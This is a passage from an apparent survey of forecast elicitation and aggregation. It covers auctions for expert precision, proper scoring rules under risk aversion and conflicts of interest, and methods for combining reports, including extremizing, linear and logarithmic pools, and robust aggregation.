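| Rule | Precision delivered | Average payment | Worst payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2.0 | 3.4 | No limit |
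| Compromise rule | 2.2 | 3.6 | −22 |
| Spherical | 2.5 | 4.1 | −6 |
| Quadratic | 4.0 | 6.0 | −10 |

At the runner-up's cost, the principal would have paid 2 for exactly the precision she asked for. Under the quadratic rule she pays three times that, for more precision than she needs. The logarithmic rule wastes the least, but its penalties are unlimited. Papakonstantinou and colleagues therefore choose the compromise rule, one of a family that runs from the logarithmic rule to the quadratic. Its payments stay close to the logarithmic rule's and have a floor, but that floor is −22 on a job that pays 3.6, which is too low to reassure many forecasters. The spherical rule looks like the better bargain to me because its floor is much higher, though it costs about an eighth more.

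Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn the principal against asking for less than she wants and relying on the winner's overshoot to make up the difference. She would have to use the winner's own bid to decide how much less to ask for, and experts would then shade their bids to get a better contract. COPE does use the winner's bid to set the effort, which works because its fee includes the rent that makes an honest bid the best one.

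The auction also extends to experts who can each reach only a limited precision. The principal decides in advance to select, say, the three cheapest, and uses the fourth-lowest cost to set their pay. She then approaches the three in random order, asks each for the highest precision they can reach, and stops when she has enough. If all three together fall short, she still has to buy what they offered, because otherwise an expert might exaggerate their precision to make sure the purchase went ahead.

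This kind of pricing can make it better to hire fewer experts. For the yes/no event, suppose five experts have research costs of $60, $75, $90, $110 and $140. If the principal knew these costs and could pay each expert exactly that much, she would hire three, for a total of $479 including the cost of the loss. If she has to pay everyone she hires the cost of the cheapest expert she doesn't hire, three experts cost $110 each, for a total of $584. Two cost $90 each, for a total of $533. She would do better to plan on two, because each additional expert raises the price of all the others.

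### When the assumptions fail

COPE assumes that the principal knows the distribution of costs. When types are spread evenly from 0, the upper end of the range doesn't affect *F*/*f*, which is the same whether they run to 1 or to 10. The lower end matters more. If the types in the constant-cost example started at 0.05, the adjusted cost of the expert at 0.08 would be 0.11, and the principal should have asked for 2.0 units instead of 1.5. Her mistake would only have reduced accuracy. Experts would still have bid honestly under the mistaken distribution, because the payments make honesty best for any rule that gives less work to higher bids.

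A distribution with two clusters is harder to handle. If some bidders are AI models with very low costs and the rest are human analysts with much higher ones, few costs lie in between, so *f* is tiny there and *F*/*f* is huge. The adjusted cost therefore rises sharply between the clusters and falls again among the analysts. Applied directly, the formula would give some experts more work than others with lower costs, who would then gain by overbidding. To prevent this, the principal has to treat a range of bids alike.

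The principal can also learn about costs over repeated rounds. In *Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2016), a buyer who knows neither the workers' skill nor their costs adjusts a posted price from one round to the next. Liu and Saona cite work from 2023 in which the principal learns the scoring rule through repeated dealings. Neither approach helps with a question that comes up only once.

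A single cost type must also fully describe each expert. But one analyst may be cheaper for a quick opinion while another, who has high starting costs but then works efficiently, is cheaper for a thorough study. Papakonstantinou and colleagues show that experts may not be honest when their cost curves cross like this. The runner-up's costs set the pay, and they may be too low to cover a more precise estimate from the expert who is cheapest at the required precision.

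An expert's skill can be private as well as her cost. This causes no trouble in the forecasting auctions as long as the payment depends on accuracy, because an expert with poor information simply has a higher cost per unit of precision. But if the principal pays by the observation, a seller who claims that each observation is twice as informative as it is appears to charge half as much for the same information. Hu and colleagues therefore test the winner's claim against the delivered data and cancel the contract if it fails. The test is lenient, so honest sellers seldom fail by bad luck. Sellers then do nearly as well as they can by slightly understating their quality and adding a small markup, and both distortions disappear as the sample grows. However, the test requires data, so if a forecaster provides only one number, the principal can't check the claim until the outcome is known.

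Shared errors do the most damage when several experts split the job. In the rising-cost example, suppose the errors in any two experts' evidence have a correlation of 0.3, and the principal combines the estimates as if they were independent. Her expected squared error is 0.65 instead of the 0.52 she planned for. The cheapest expert alone would have given her 0.65, so the other two added nothing. Each expert's contract still works, since it depends only on that expert's error, but she has miscalculated how much work to buy and from whom. For a related reason, Braverman and Oshri don't try to hire more than one expert. The value of one expert's research can depend on what the others are able to find out, and then no simple auction will pick the right team.

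All the forecasting schemes above also need an outcome to score against. Papakonstantinou and colleagues have a version that instead scores each expert against the others' combined reports. It belongs with the methods for questions whose answer never becomes known.

The hardest assumption to meet is that experts can pay when they do badly. If the principal in the constant-cost example forgives the winner's debts, the payment becomes 0.42 − 0.5 × squared error or zero, whichever is larger. An expert who does the 1.5 units of work then expects to be paid 0.27, or 0.15 after costs, while one who does nothing and reports the prior mean expects 0.19. Forgiveness therefore removes the incentive to work. It also ruins the auction, because even the expert with a type of 0.5 would now like to win the job and do nothing.

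Braverman and Oshri suggest keeping the contract but barring any report that could cost experts more than they can pay. In their auction for the yes/no event, an expert who can lose at most $1,000 could not report a probability above 73%. The signal in the example leads to a report of 80% or 20%, so this expert could not use it at that price, however little the research costs.

A better approach is to design the payments around the limit from the start. *Brave New Data* (2026) does this for an expert who starts with private information and then searches for evidence, when payments can never be negative. The expert's initial beliefs affect where searching is worthwhile, and the buyer's best contract offers the same bonus for a discovery across a range of initial reports. The buyer gives up some of the fine sorting that COPE achieves, because that sorting depends on being able to charge the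 expert.

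## Adjusting payments for risk aversion and outside interests

The payments described so far are designed for experts who care only about how much money they will make on average. Many experts also dislike risk, and some have a stake in the principal's decision or in the event being forecast. Any of these can lead an expert to misreport under a strictly proper rule.

### Shading towards the middle

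In Liu and Saona's example, which uses the quadratic score on a $100 scale, an expert believes a project has a 75% chance of succeeding. Reporting 75% earns $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, or $81.25 on average. Reporting 50% earns $75 either way. A cautious enough expert would prefer the certain $75.

Liu and Saona measure caution with exponential utility, in which an expert values a payment of *s* dollars at −e^(−*θs*), and a higher *θ* means more dislike of risk. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure sum the expert would accept instead. If *θ* is 0.01 per dollar, a coin toss for $100 has a certainty equivalent of about $38, and the expert does best in the example by reporting about 68%. If *θ* is 0.023, the certainty equivalent is $26, and a report of 50% is just as good for the expert as an honest one, but 63% is better than both.

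The distortion grows with the size of the payments, but the principal needs large payments to make experts work. A less cautious expert might value a 50% chance of $100 at $46 and a 50% chance of $300 at $114. For the yes/no event, under the quadratic score on its $1,000 scale, this expert would report 63% instead of 80% after a "yes" signal. The research costs $90 but would be worth only about $40 to them, so they wouldn't do it.

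The $300 prize for naming the right side works better. Under that rule, research is worth $97 to the same expert, slightly more than to a risk-neutral one, because an expert who skips it has only a 50% chance of winning, and research makes the payment more certain as well as higher on average. But an expert who is risk-averse enough to value a coin toss for $300 at less than about $82 won't do the research, because even an 80% chance of winning leaves too much risk.

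### Correcting the payments when risk aversion is known

An expert with exponential utility chooses the report that gives the lowest average of e^(−*θs*). The principal can therefore choose these transformed payments first, making sure that honesty minimises their average, and then work out the dollar amounts. Liu and Saona show that this is the earlier picture of curves and tangents turned upside down. The transformed payments must come from tangents to a positive curve *G* that never sags, so that for a report *r* and an outcome *x* (1 or 0) the payment is

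*s* = −(1/*θ*) ln[*G*(*r*) + *G*′(*r*)(*x* − *r*)].

It is easier to start from a proper score *h* that always lies between 0 and 1. Measuring money in units of the largest payment, the principal pays

*s* = −(1/*θ*) ln[1 − *h* + *h*e^(−*θ*)].

This is the certainty equivalent of a ticket that wins the largest payment with probability *h*. For the expert who values a coin toss for $100 at $38, an honest report of 75% now earns $89.80 if the event happens and $32.37 if it doesn't, while a report of 50% earns $64.26 either way. The expert values the first gamble at $72.07, so they prefer to report honestly.

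The principal has to know *θ*, though. If she offers these payments to a risk-neutral expert who believes the probability is 75%, the expert will report 87%.

Liu and Saona also find the rule that gives the strongest incentive to do research when every payment must lie between $0 and $1. If the prior is 50%, the best rule is still the prize for naming the right side, whatever the value of *θ*. With other priors the payments change. For the event with a 10% prior and *θ* = 1, an expert who says "below" gets $1 if the event doesn't happen and nothing if it does. An expert who says "above" gets $1 if the event happens and 83 cents if it doesn't. Research now protects the expert against a rare loss, which a cautious person will work harder to avoid than to win a rare prize.

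When research moves the forecast to 30% or 5%, as in the earlier example, the new rule gives an incentive of 0.067, compared with 0.030 if the principal transforms the V-shaped rule for risk-neutral experts. But with the new rule, the principal pays an expert who does the research about 94 cents on average, instead of 12. The rule suits a principal with a cap on each payment, but not one who wants to spend as little as possible.

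If she doesn't know *θ* at all, she can learn little more with fixed payments than which side of 50% the expert is on. Apart from rules that ignore the report, the only rules that keep experts honest whatever their *θ* pay one amount if the outcome the expert called more likely occurs and a smaller amount if it doesn't. She has slightly more freedom in setting payments for reports of exactly 0% or 100%.

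### Paying in lottery tickets

The principal can get an expert's exact probability without knowing how risk-averse the expert is, by paying with a chance to win a fixed prize. Under the *binarized scoring rule*, which Hossain and Okui proposed in 2013, the expert's chance of winning is their quadratic score on a scale from 0 to 1. The expert gets either the prize or nothing, so they prefer a higher chance of winning however much they dislike risk, and they get the highest chance by reporting honestly.

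This stops risk attitudes from affecting what experts report, but they still affect whether experts do the work. In the yes/no example, research raises the chance of winning by nine percentage points. With a $1,000 prize, that increase is worth $90 to a risk-neutral expert, $113 to one who values a coin toss for $300 at $114, and $45 to one who values the same toss at $64.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people answer honestly under this rule. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, and asked for the probability of red. The students already had the right answer, so any other report was a mistake or a deliberate departure. The prize was $8. For a student who had been told 80%, the choices looked like this:

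| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Each version of the experiment had three sessions, with a target of 20 students per session and ten rounds of guesses. In the main version, students learned that honesty maximised their chance of winning and saw the chances of winning for any report they considered. According to the working paper *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), more than 40% of reports were wrong, with errors that tended towards 50%, and only 15% of students consistently told the truth.

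When Danz and colleagues hid the chances and gave students no numbers about the incentives, students made far fewer false reports. Their remaining errors had no systematic direction, so the task itself hadn't confused them. A calculator that combined the two chances into one removed the bias towards the centre, but false reports remained common. In another version, students didn't forecast at all and only had to pick a pair of chances from the list, yet most still didn't choose the best pair.

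The table suggests why. Lowering a report from 80% to 70% gains 15 percentage points if the urn is blue and loses five if it is red, which looks like a good trade to anyone who ignores how likely each color is. On average, the mistake loses one percentage point, or eight cents. Professional forecasters playing for larger prizes might be more careful, but the same mistake would lose them the same small share of the prize.

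A principal could tell experts that honesty is best without giving them the numbers, but this may stop working if she hires the same people repeatedly. When students saw their chances of winning only at the end of each round, they made few false reports at first, but the rate gradually rose to that of students who had seen all the information from the start. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), the same economists conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honesty.

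Small distortions matter more once the principal combines reports. If two experts with independent signals both believe an event is 80% likely but report 70%, she announces 84% instead of 94%.

### Why a larger crowd does not remove the cost of risk

Dividing the work among many experts so that each bears only a tiny risk doesn't eliminate the extra cost of risk aversion, even though experts dislike large gambles much more than small ones. Bloedel and Segal (2023) prove this in a very general setting in *The Costly Wisdom of Inattentive Crowds*. Their experts choose what to learn about a common unknown, at a cost that depends on how their beliefs change. The principal wants to obtain a given body of information as cheaply as possible and can use any sequence of reports and payments. A prediction market, where experts trade on the outcome, achieves the first-best cost if they are risk neutral,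 but no scheme comes close to it if they are risk averse, even with a very large crowd of experts who each contribute very little.

Bloedel and Segal attribute the loss to the combination of hidden effort and hidden information. For example, suppose an expert wins a prize for naming the right side, and a signal that is right 55% of the time costs $9. Research raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%, so the prize must be $180 to cover that cost. For the expert who values a coin toss for $300 at $114, the risk in that prize is equivalent to losing a little over $13.

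Suppose 100 other experts replace this one, each with a signal that is right 50.5% of the time and costs nine cents. Together they provide about as much information. Each expert's research raises the chance of winning by only half a percentage point, so the prize must be $18, a tenth of the original, even though the research costs a hundredth as much. The cost of risk rises with the square of the prize, so it is a little over 13 cents per expert, and the total across all 100 is the same as before.

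### When the prize is worth more in one outcome

Paying in lottery tickets also encourages honest reports only if the expert values the prize equally in every outcome. Suppose an analyst will lose their job if a product fails, and would find the prize twice as useful then. If they believe failure has a 50% chance, their best report is 67%, because it raises their chance of winning if the product fails, when they need the money more, and lowers it if the product succeeds.

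Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, shows how to detect such misreporting with one more question. The principal needs an action that makes the event at least slightly more likely, such as donating to a candidate's campaign if the event is that candidate's victory. After the report, she offers the expert a choice of two coin tosses. In the first, either the expert gets the prize and the principal donates, or neither happens. In the second, either the expert gets the prize or the principal donates, but not both. An expert who values the prize more if the candidate wins will choose the first toss, and will have reported too high a probability. An expert who chooses the second reported too low a probability, and one who is indifferent reported honestly. The choice doesn't show how large the error is.

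### Experts who gain from the decision

More often the expert has a stake in what the principal does. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. In the example in the later conference version, a company's strategy officer asks a division head about demand for a new product that the division would develop.

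Suppose the company develops the product if the reported chance of high demand is at least 50%, and development is worth $1,000 to the division head whatever the demand turns out to be. A division head who believes the chance is 40% can get the product developed by reporting 50%. Under a quadratic score with a scale of *K* dollars, this lie costs the division head *K* × 0.1² on average, so *K* must be at least $100,000 to prevent it. The company could instead ask only whether the chance is above or below 50%, and pay a prize if the answer is "above" and demand is high, or "below" and demand is not high. A division head who believes the chance is 40% and says "above" lowers their chance of winning from 60% to 40%, so a prize of $5,000 is enough to prevent the lie.

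| Division head's belief | Scale of quadratic score needed | Prize needed for naming the right side |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $11,111 | $1,667 |
| 40% | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| 49% | $10,000,000 | $50,000 |

Neither payment can stop every lie, because the amount needed grows without limit as the expert's belief approaches 50%. But the principal is nearly indifferent about developing the product when the chance of success is close to 50%. If a success earns her $50,000 and a failure loses her $50,000, developing the product at a 49% chance of success costs her $1,000 on average. At 40% it costs her $10,000, so the $5,000 prize is easier to justify.

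If the principal knows what the division head stands to gain from her decision, she can cancel that gain. Boutilier's *compensation rule* pays an ordinary proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. Here she deducts $1,000 if she develops the product, so only the score affects the report. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form. The principal doesn't have to reveal her threshold in advance, as long as the expert can later check which decision she took.

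The division head may refuse a contract with a $1,000 deduction. Adding $1,000 to every payment turns the deduction into a bonus for abandoning the product and keeps the incentives the same. If the division head expects the principal to go ahead with the product without a forecast, the principal needs to pay about $1,000 to get one, because otherwise the division head does better by staying silent.

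The compensation is smaller when interests partly agree. Suppose development brings the division head $1,000 if demand is high and costs them $500 if it is low. The division head wants to develop whenever the chance of high demand is above one third, and the company wants to whenever it is at least 50%, so they disagree only between those two figures. For reports in that range, the company abandons the product but gives the division head what development would have brought them, paying $1,000 if demand is high and charging $500 if it is low. A division head who believes the chance is 40% expects $100 from this, the same as from reporting 50% or more and getting the product developed. Adding a small payment based on a strictly proper score makes honesty strictly better.

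This requires the principal to see the outcome whichever decision she makes. The mayor will know whether it rained even if the ceremony was indoors, but a company may never find out the demand for a product it didn't make.

The principal also needs to know the expert's interests fairly well. If she knows the gain from development to within $100, at most $100 of outside incentive remains after the deduction. With a $10,000 quadratic score, the expert then never gains by misreporting by more than ten percentage points. Boutilier recommends making the penalties steepest near the beliefs at which the principal would change her decision, since errors elsewhere don't affect what she does.

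### Putting the payment where reports move the decision

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider a principal who doesn't know her experts' outside interests but knows a limit on their total size. In their example, a city has $5 million to pay 20 experts for reporting the probability of a severe flood. It will spend $30 million on flood barriers, plus $100 million times the average reported probability. An expert who reports 90% gets about $124,600 if the flood happens and $49,600 if it doesn't.

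Suppose one expert will earn a tenth of a cent for every dollar the city spends. Raising their report by one percentage point raises spending by $50,000 and earns them $50. Under the quadratic rule in the example, it also lowers their expected payment by about $4. The gain is proportional to the exaggeration, but the loss grows with its square, so the expert expects to earn the most by exaggerating by six points, which adds $300,000 to the city's spending. If all 20 experts had the same interest, spending would rise by $6 million.

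Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no finite payment budget eliminates manipulation if the decision depends on the reports and experts may have outside interests. A very small exaggeration barely lowers an expert's expected payment under a proper score, so even a small outside interest makes some exaggeration worthwhile. The city can reduce the effect by raising the payment budget, by making its spending less responsive to the reports, or by spreading a given total of outside interests over more experts. Decisions that jump at a threshold are especially vulnerable, because manipulation can shift them by at least a sixteenth of the jump, however large the payment budget.

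Their *adaptive payment* spreads half of the incentive evenly over all reports and puts the other half where reports most influence the decision. When spending rises steadily with the reported probability, as it does here, this is the quadratic rule. Suppose instead that the city relies on one expert and its spending changes only between reports of 20% and 40%. A small error in that range then costs the expert three times as much as under the quadratic rule with the same budget, which reduces the exaggeration there to a third. A small error elsewhere costs half as much as under the quadratic rule.

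Wüthrich and colleagues show that for a family of such decisions, no scheme can improve on this by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor. The constant is large, and for 20 experts the proven lower and upper limits on manipulation differ by a factor of more than 30,000. The result is therefore more useful for predicting how manipulation changes with the budget and the size of the panel than for estimating how much manipulation to expect.

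A finite budget can be enough if the outside interest is a bribe. Suppose a construction firm offers one expert a tenth of a cent for each dollar the city spends, and this raises spending by $300,000. The firm must also pay the bribe on the $30 million that the city would have spent anyway, so the bribe costs at least $30,000. It is worth paying only if the firm makes more than ten cents on each extra dollar.

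This protection depends on the firm being unable to see the reports and pay for them directly. If it could, it would need only about $104 to compensate an expert for exaggerating by five points. That exaggeration would raise spending by $250,000, which is worth $12,500 to a firm with a 5% profit margin. The city should therefore keep individual reports secret.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

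Sometimes the forecast itself affects the event. If an expert predicts high inflation, people may buy goods early and push prices up. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this by letting the event's probability move part of the way from its original value *p* towards the forecast. If it moves a fraction *α* of the way, and *α* is less than one half, the best report under the quadratic score is

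*p* + *α*(2*p* − 1)/(2 − 4*α*),

or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose *p* is 70% and the probability moves a quarter of the way toward the expert's forecast. An honest forecast of 70% leaves the probability unchanged and is exactly right. A forecast of 80% moves the probability to 72.5%, so it is wrong by 7.5 points, but the expected score rises from 79 to 79.5 cents on the one-dollar scale because the event has become more predictable. If the probability moves at least halfway, the expert maximizes the expected score by forecasting 100%.

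Chan proves that every strictly proper rule has this problem unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. The direction of the error depends on how people react to the forecast. If a confident forecast makes supporters of the leading candidate stay at home, the election becomes less predictable, and experts score better with forecasts closer to 50%. A principal who doesn't know how people will react can't correct the error by choosing a different proper rule.

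Chan's remedy is to pay a flat fee and use an audit that is more likely to catch larger misreports. The expert then does best by reporting *p*. Adding an audit to the quadratic score also reduces misreporting. If the chance of being caught equals the square of the misreport and the fine is a dollar, the expert in the example reports 73.3% instead of 80%. But an audit needs evidence of what the expert believed, such as working papers, and an honest mistake can look like a lie. If the forecast affects the event only when people hear about it, the principal can avoid the problem by keeping the forecast private until the outcome is known.

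Experts may also be able to change the outcome, and any payment for accuracy gives them a reason to. Under the $1,000 quadratic score, someone who has reported a 20% chance that a software release will be on time receives $960 if it is late and $360 if it is on time. An employee who made that report and can raise the chance of a delay by ten points gains an expected $60 by doing so. According to Wüthrich and colleagues, Shi and others found in 2009 that removing every incentive for such sabotage can multiply the principal's costs by the number of experts. Asking people who can't affect the result is usually cheaper.

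## Combining the reports into one forecast

Once the reports are in, the principal has to turn them into one number. Averaging them, as most people would, goes wrong even when every expert is honest and has done the work.

### Reports that all contain the prior

Suppose the unknown quantity has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1. Two experts each make one observation with an error variance of 1, and they see 2 and 1. An honest expert reports their posterior mean, which here is halfway between the prior mean and the observation, so the reports are 1 and 0.5. Their average is 0.75. But someone with both observations would weight the prior mean and each observation equally, and forecast (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.

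The average is too low because each report already gives the prior mean half the weight. Averaging keeps that weight at half, when it should be a third. Hiring more experts doesn't fix this, since the average of a thousand such reports would be close to half the true value. Averaging ten reports gives an expected squared error of 0.275, which is worse than the 0.25 the principal could get by combining three reports correctly.

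To correct for this, she weights each report by its precision, removes the surplus copies of the prior, and divides by the total precision. Let *m*₀ be the prior mean, *t* the prior's precision, *mᵢ* the report of expert *i* and *qᵢ* the precision of that expert's signal. With *n* experts, the forecast is

[Σ (*t* + *qᵢ*)*mᵢ* − (*n* − 1)*t* *m*₀] / (*t* + Σ *qᵢ*).

In the example, this is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 0)/3 = 1. The principal needs to know each expert's precision, which she can infer from the effort she paid for or learn by also asking how confident the expert is.

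In the model of Luo and colleagues, experts report their raw observations, so the reports don't include the prior. But experts minimize their expected squared-error penalty by reporting the posterior mean, so the principal should convert each observation into a posterior mean before scoring it.

For a yes/no event with signals that are independent given the outcome, the person combining the reports multiplies the experts' odds and divides by the prior odds once for every expert after the first. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example with a prior of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and two experts who each report odds of 8 to 1. Multiplying the two reports gives 64 to 1, or 98.5%, and dividing by the prior odds once gives the correct answer of 16 to 1, or 94.1%.

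In the running yes/no example, the prior odds are even, so they don't need to be divided out, and two reports of 80% combine to 94%. If the principal averages the reports instead, she announces 80%. At $3,000 per unit of loss, this mistake costs her about $41 on average. It cuts the value of the second expert from $127 to $86, which is less than the $90 that expert's research costs. A principal who averages should therefore hire one expert, while one who combines the reports correctly should hire three.

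### Pushing the average outward

Forecasters have long known that averaged probabilities are too close to 50%. A common fix, called *extremizing*, pushes the average towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, usually by multiplying the average log-odds (the logarithms of the odds) by a number above one. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) cites evidence that this improves forecasts of international events, but criticises it as an ad hoc fix for an average that rests on the wrong model. The double-counted prior is a better reason to extremize. In the normal example, the average is 0.75, and the correct forecast is 4/3 as far from the prior mean. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) finds that extremizing also improves forecasts of quantities.

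How far to push the average depends on how much evidence the experts share. Neyman illustrates this with the earlier coin, whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts have each seen one flip come up heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds. The right combined forecast is also two thirds if they saw the same flip, but three quarters if they saw different flips. Neyman reports that Satopää and others (2014) got good results in practice by doubling the average log-odds.

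The same adjustment can make forecasts less accurate when they draw on little independent evidence. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log-odds of averaged AI forecasts by √3, which turns 80% into 92%. This worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

The aggregator should also push the average away from the prior, which may be far from 50%. Consider the event with a 10% prior, for which research moves an expert's forecast to 30% or 5%. If two experts with independent signals both report 30%, each has found evidence that the event is more likely than the prior, and the correct forecast is 62%. Doubling the average log-odds gives 16%, because doubling moves any forecast below 50% closer to 0%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl and Grushka-Cockayne, 2017) similarly finds that the best rule doesn't always make the average more extreme.

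A principal with past outcomes can use them to estimate both the direction and the size of the adjustment. *AIA Forecaster* shows that extremizing is a special case of Platt scaling, a standard correction that multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. Extremizing leaves out the added number, which is the part that can remove the prior.

### Linear and logarithmic pools

The principal often doesn't know the prior or how the experts' evidence is related. The two most common methods in that case are averages. A *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities. A *logarithmic pool* is a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to add up to 100%. With two outcomes, this is the same as taking a weighted average of the log-odds.

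Suppose one expert reports 90% and another 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool is 70%. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is 3 to 1, so the logarithmic pool is 75%. If the prior was 50% and the second expert has no information, the right answer is 90%, and both pools are too low. But if the prior was 90%, the first expert may be the one who learned nothing, and then the right answer is 50%. No formula that uses only the two reports can be right in both cases.

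The pools differ most when a report is extreme. For reports of 0.1% and 50%, the logarithmic pool is about 3% and the linear pool about 25%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) favors the logarithmic pool when the experts are *calibrated*, meaning that events they give a 0.1% chance happen one time in a thousand. A calibrated expert needs very strong evidence to report 0.1%, while a report of 50% gives no evidence either way. But one expert who carelessly reports 0% brings the logarithmic pool to 0%, unless another reports 100%.

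Logarithmic pools also give more consistent results when new information arrives. Suppose everyone learns something that multiplies the odds by four. The principal can update the pooled forecast herself, or she can ask the experts to update theirs and pool again. With the logarithmic pool, she gets 92% either way. With the linear pool, she gets 90% if she updates the pooled forecast and 89% if the experts update theirs.

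### Matching the pool to the payment

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, match a pool to each scoring rule. The pooled forecast is the probability at which the slope of the rule's convex curve equals the weighted average of the slopes at the experts' reports. For the quadratic score, the slope is 2*p* − 1, so averaging slopes is the same as averaging probabilities, which gives the linear pool. For the logarithmic rule, the slope is the log-odds, and averaging these gives the logarithmic pool.

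Unless all the experts agree, the matching pool scores better than the weighted average of their own scores, whatever the outcome. No other forecast guarantees a larger improvement. The table shows this for the reports of 90% and 50%, using the quadratic score on its one-dollar scale.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two experts' scores | 0.87 | 0.47 |
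| 70% (linear pool) | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 75% (logarithmic pool) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The linear pool gains four cents either way. The other two forecasts gain more if the event happens but lose money if it doesn't. On the graph, the average of the experts' tangents is a line below the curve. Raising that line until it touches the curve gives the pooled forecast, and the distance it rises is the guaranteed gain.

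This is a good argument for a forecaster who is paid by a scoring rule and subcontracts the work to experts for shares of the same rule, because the matching pool guarantees that forecaster a profit. It is weaker for a principal who wants the most accurate forecast. She would compare the pool with what the experts know together, but Neyman and Roughgarden compare it only with an expert picked at random. If every expert reports 80%, every matching pool also gives 80%, even when the combined evidence supports 94%.

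### Guarding against the worst case

In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) use the stricter benchmark. They compare the principal's forecast with that of someone who sees all the signals and knows exactly how they arise. The principal's *regret* is the expected squared difference between the two forecasts in the situation that is worst for her aggregation rule.

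If the person combining the reports can assume nothing about the experts, she can do no better than always forecasting 50%, which has a regret of 0.25. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, each expert sees a different one, and the event happens if the coins differ. Each expert honestly reports 50%, although together they know the answer. Two reports are much more useful under some restrictions on the evidence.

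| What the principal can assume | Regret of the simple average | Lowest regret a known rule achieves | Limit that no rule can beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert knows everything the other knows | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Signals are independent given the outcome | 0.0625 | 0.0226 | 0.0225 |

At $3,000 per unit of loss, the simple average can cost her up to $188 and the better rules up to about $68.

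When the signals are independent, she needs only the prior to use the correct formula. Arieli and colleagues suggest using the average of the two reports as a guess for the prior. If the reports are 90% and 50%, the guess is 70% and the forecast is 79%. This rule has a regret of 0.0260. Chen and colleagues multiply each expert's log-odds by a constant and add the results. With the right constant, their rule achieves the regret of 0.0226 shown in the table.

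In another setting, the experts learn only about a hidden condition that makes the event more or less likely, such as a weather pattern that brings rain on 70% of days. The best constant is then about 0.585, which combines forecasts of 90% and 50% into 78%. The regret is 0.0255, compared with 0.0311 for the rule based on a guess of the prior. The two experts' constants add up to 1.17, so the rule is a logarithmic pool that pushes the forecast slightly away from 50%.

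These guarantees apply to two experts, and those for larger groups are surprisingly weak. As the number of experts with independent signals grows, the lowest regret the principal can guarantee rises towards 0.25, because the evidence would settle the question for someone who knew the prior, but she doesn't know it. Arieli and colleagues give an example in which three quarters of a large crowd say 75% and the rest say 25%. This pattern shows that the event will happen if the prior was 50%, but that it won't if the prior was 70%, because in that case 96% of the crowd would have said 75% if the event were going to happen.

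### Asking experts what others will say

The experts in that crowd know the prior, and the principal can learn what she needs by asking each of them to predict how many others will say 75%.

| | Prior of 50% | Prior of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of experts who say 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Average prediction of that share | 56% | 88% |
| Does the event happen? | Yes | No |

In the first case, "yes" is more popular than the crowd predicted, and in the second it is less popular. The "surprisingly popular" method of Prelec and others (2017) therefore chooses the answer that more people give than the crowd predicted. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that votes alone aren't enough because the principal can't interpret them without knowing how people would have voted if the truth were different. People's predictions contain this information.

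Experts' predictions of each other's reports also help when the forecast is a quantity. In the normal example, the expert who reports 1 expects the other to have seen 1 and therefore to report 0.5. The expert who reports 0.5 predicts 0.25. Suppose the principal knows that the two are equally well informed but doesn't know the prior. The predictions differ by half as much as the reports, so each report must be half private evidence and half prior. An expert would expect the other's report to match their own only if their own were 0, so the prior mean is 0. The principal can then use the correction formula and get 1.

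Palley and Soll (2019) use the same two questions for a crowd whose members share some of their evidence. They move the average estimate away from the average prediction of what others will say, which reduces the weight on the shared evidence. The principal can pay for the predictions by scoring them against the actual reports, as she did when three experts all saw the same number.

All these methods need experts who have a fair idea of what the others might know. In *Collective Intelligence in Science* (2026), Osipov and Osipov describe three equally likely possibilities, the first of which is that a scientific hypothesis is true. One expert has ruled out the second possibility and another has ruled out the third, so together they could prove the hypothesis, but each honestly reports 50%. After seeing each other's numbers, they stay at 50% if they think their evidence overlaps completely,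 reach 100% if they think it is separate, and reach 69% in one intermediate case. The principal would do better to have them share their evidence.

### Learning weights from earlier questions

A principal who asks the same experts many questions can estimate how to weight them. Neyman gives the best weights for squared error when the forecast starts from the prior and adds a multiple of each expert's departure from it. For two equally informed experts, each weight is

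*v* / (*v* + *c*),

where *v* is the variance of an expert's departures from the prior and *c* is the covariance between the two experts' departures. If the experts always see the same evidence, *c* equals *v* and the weights are one half, which is a simple average. In the normal example, *c* is half of *v*, so the weights are two thirds and the forecast is again 1. If the departures are uncorrelated, she should add them in full.

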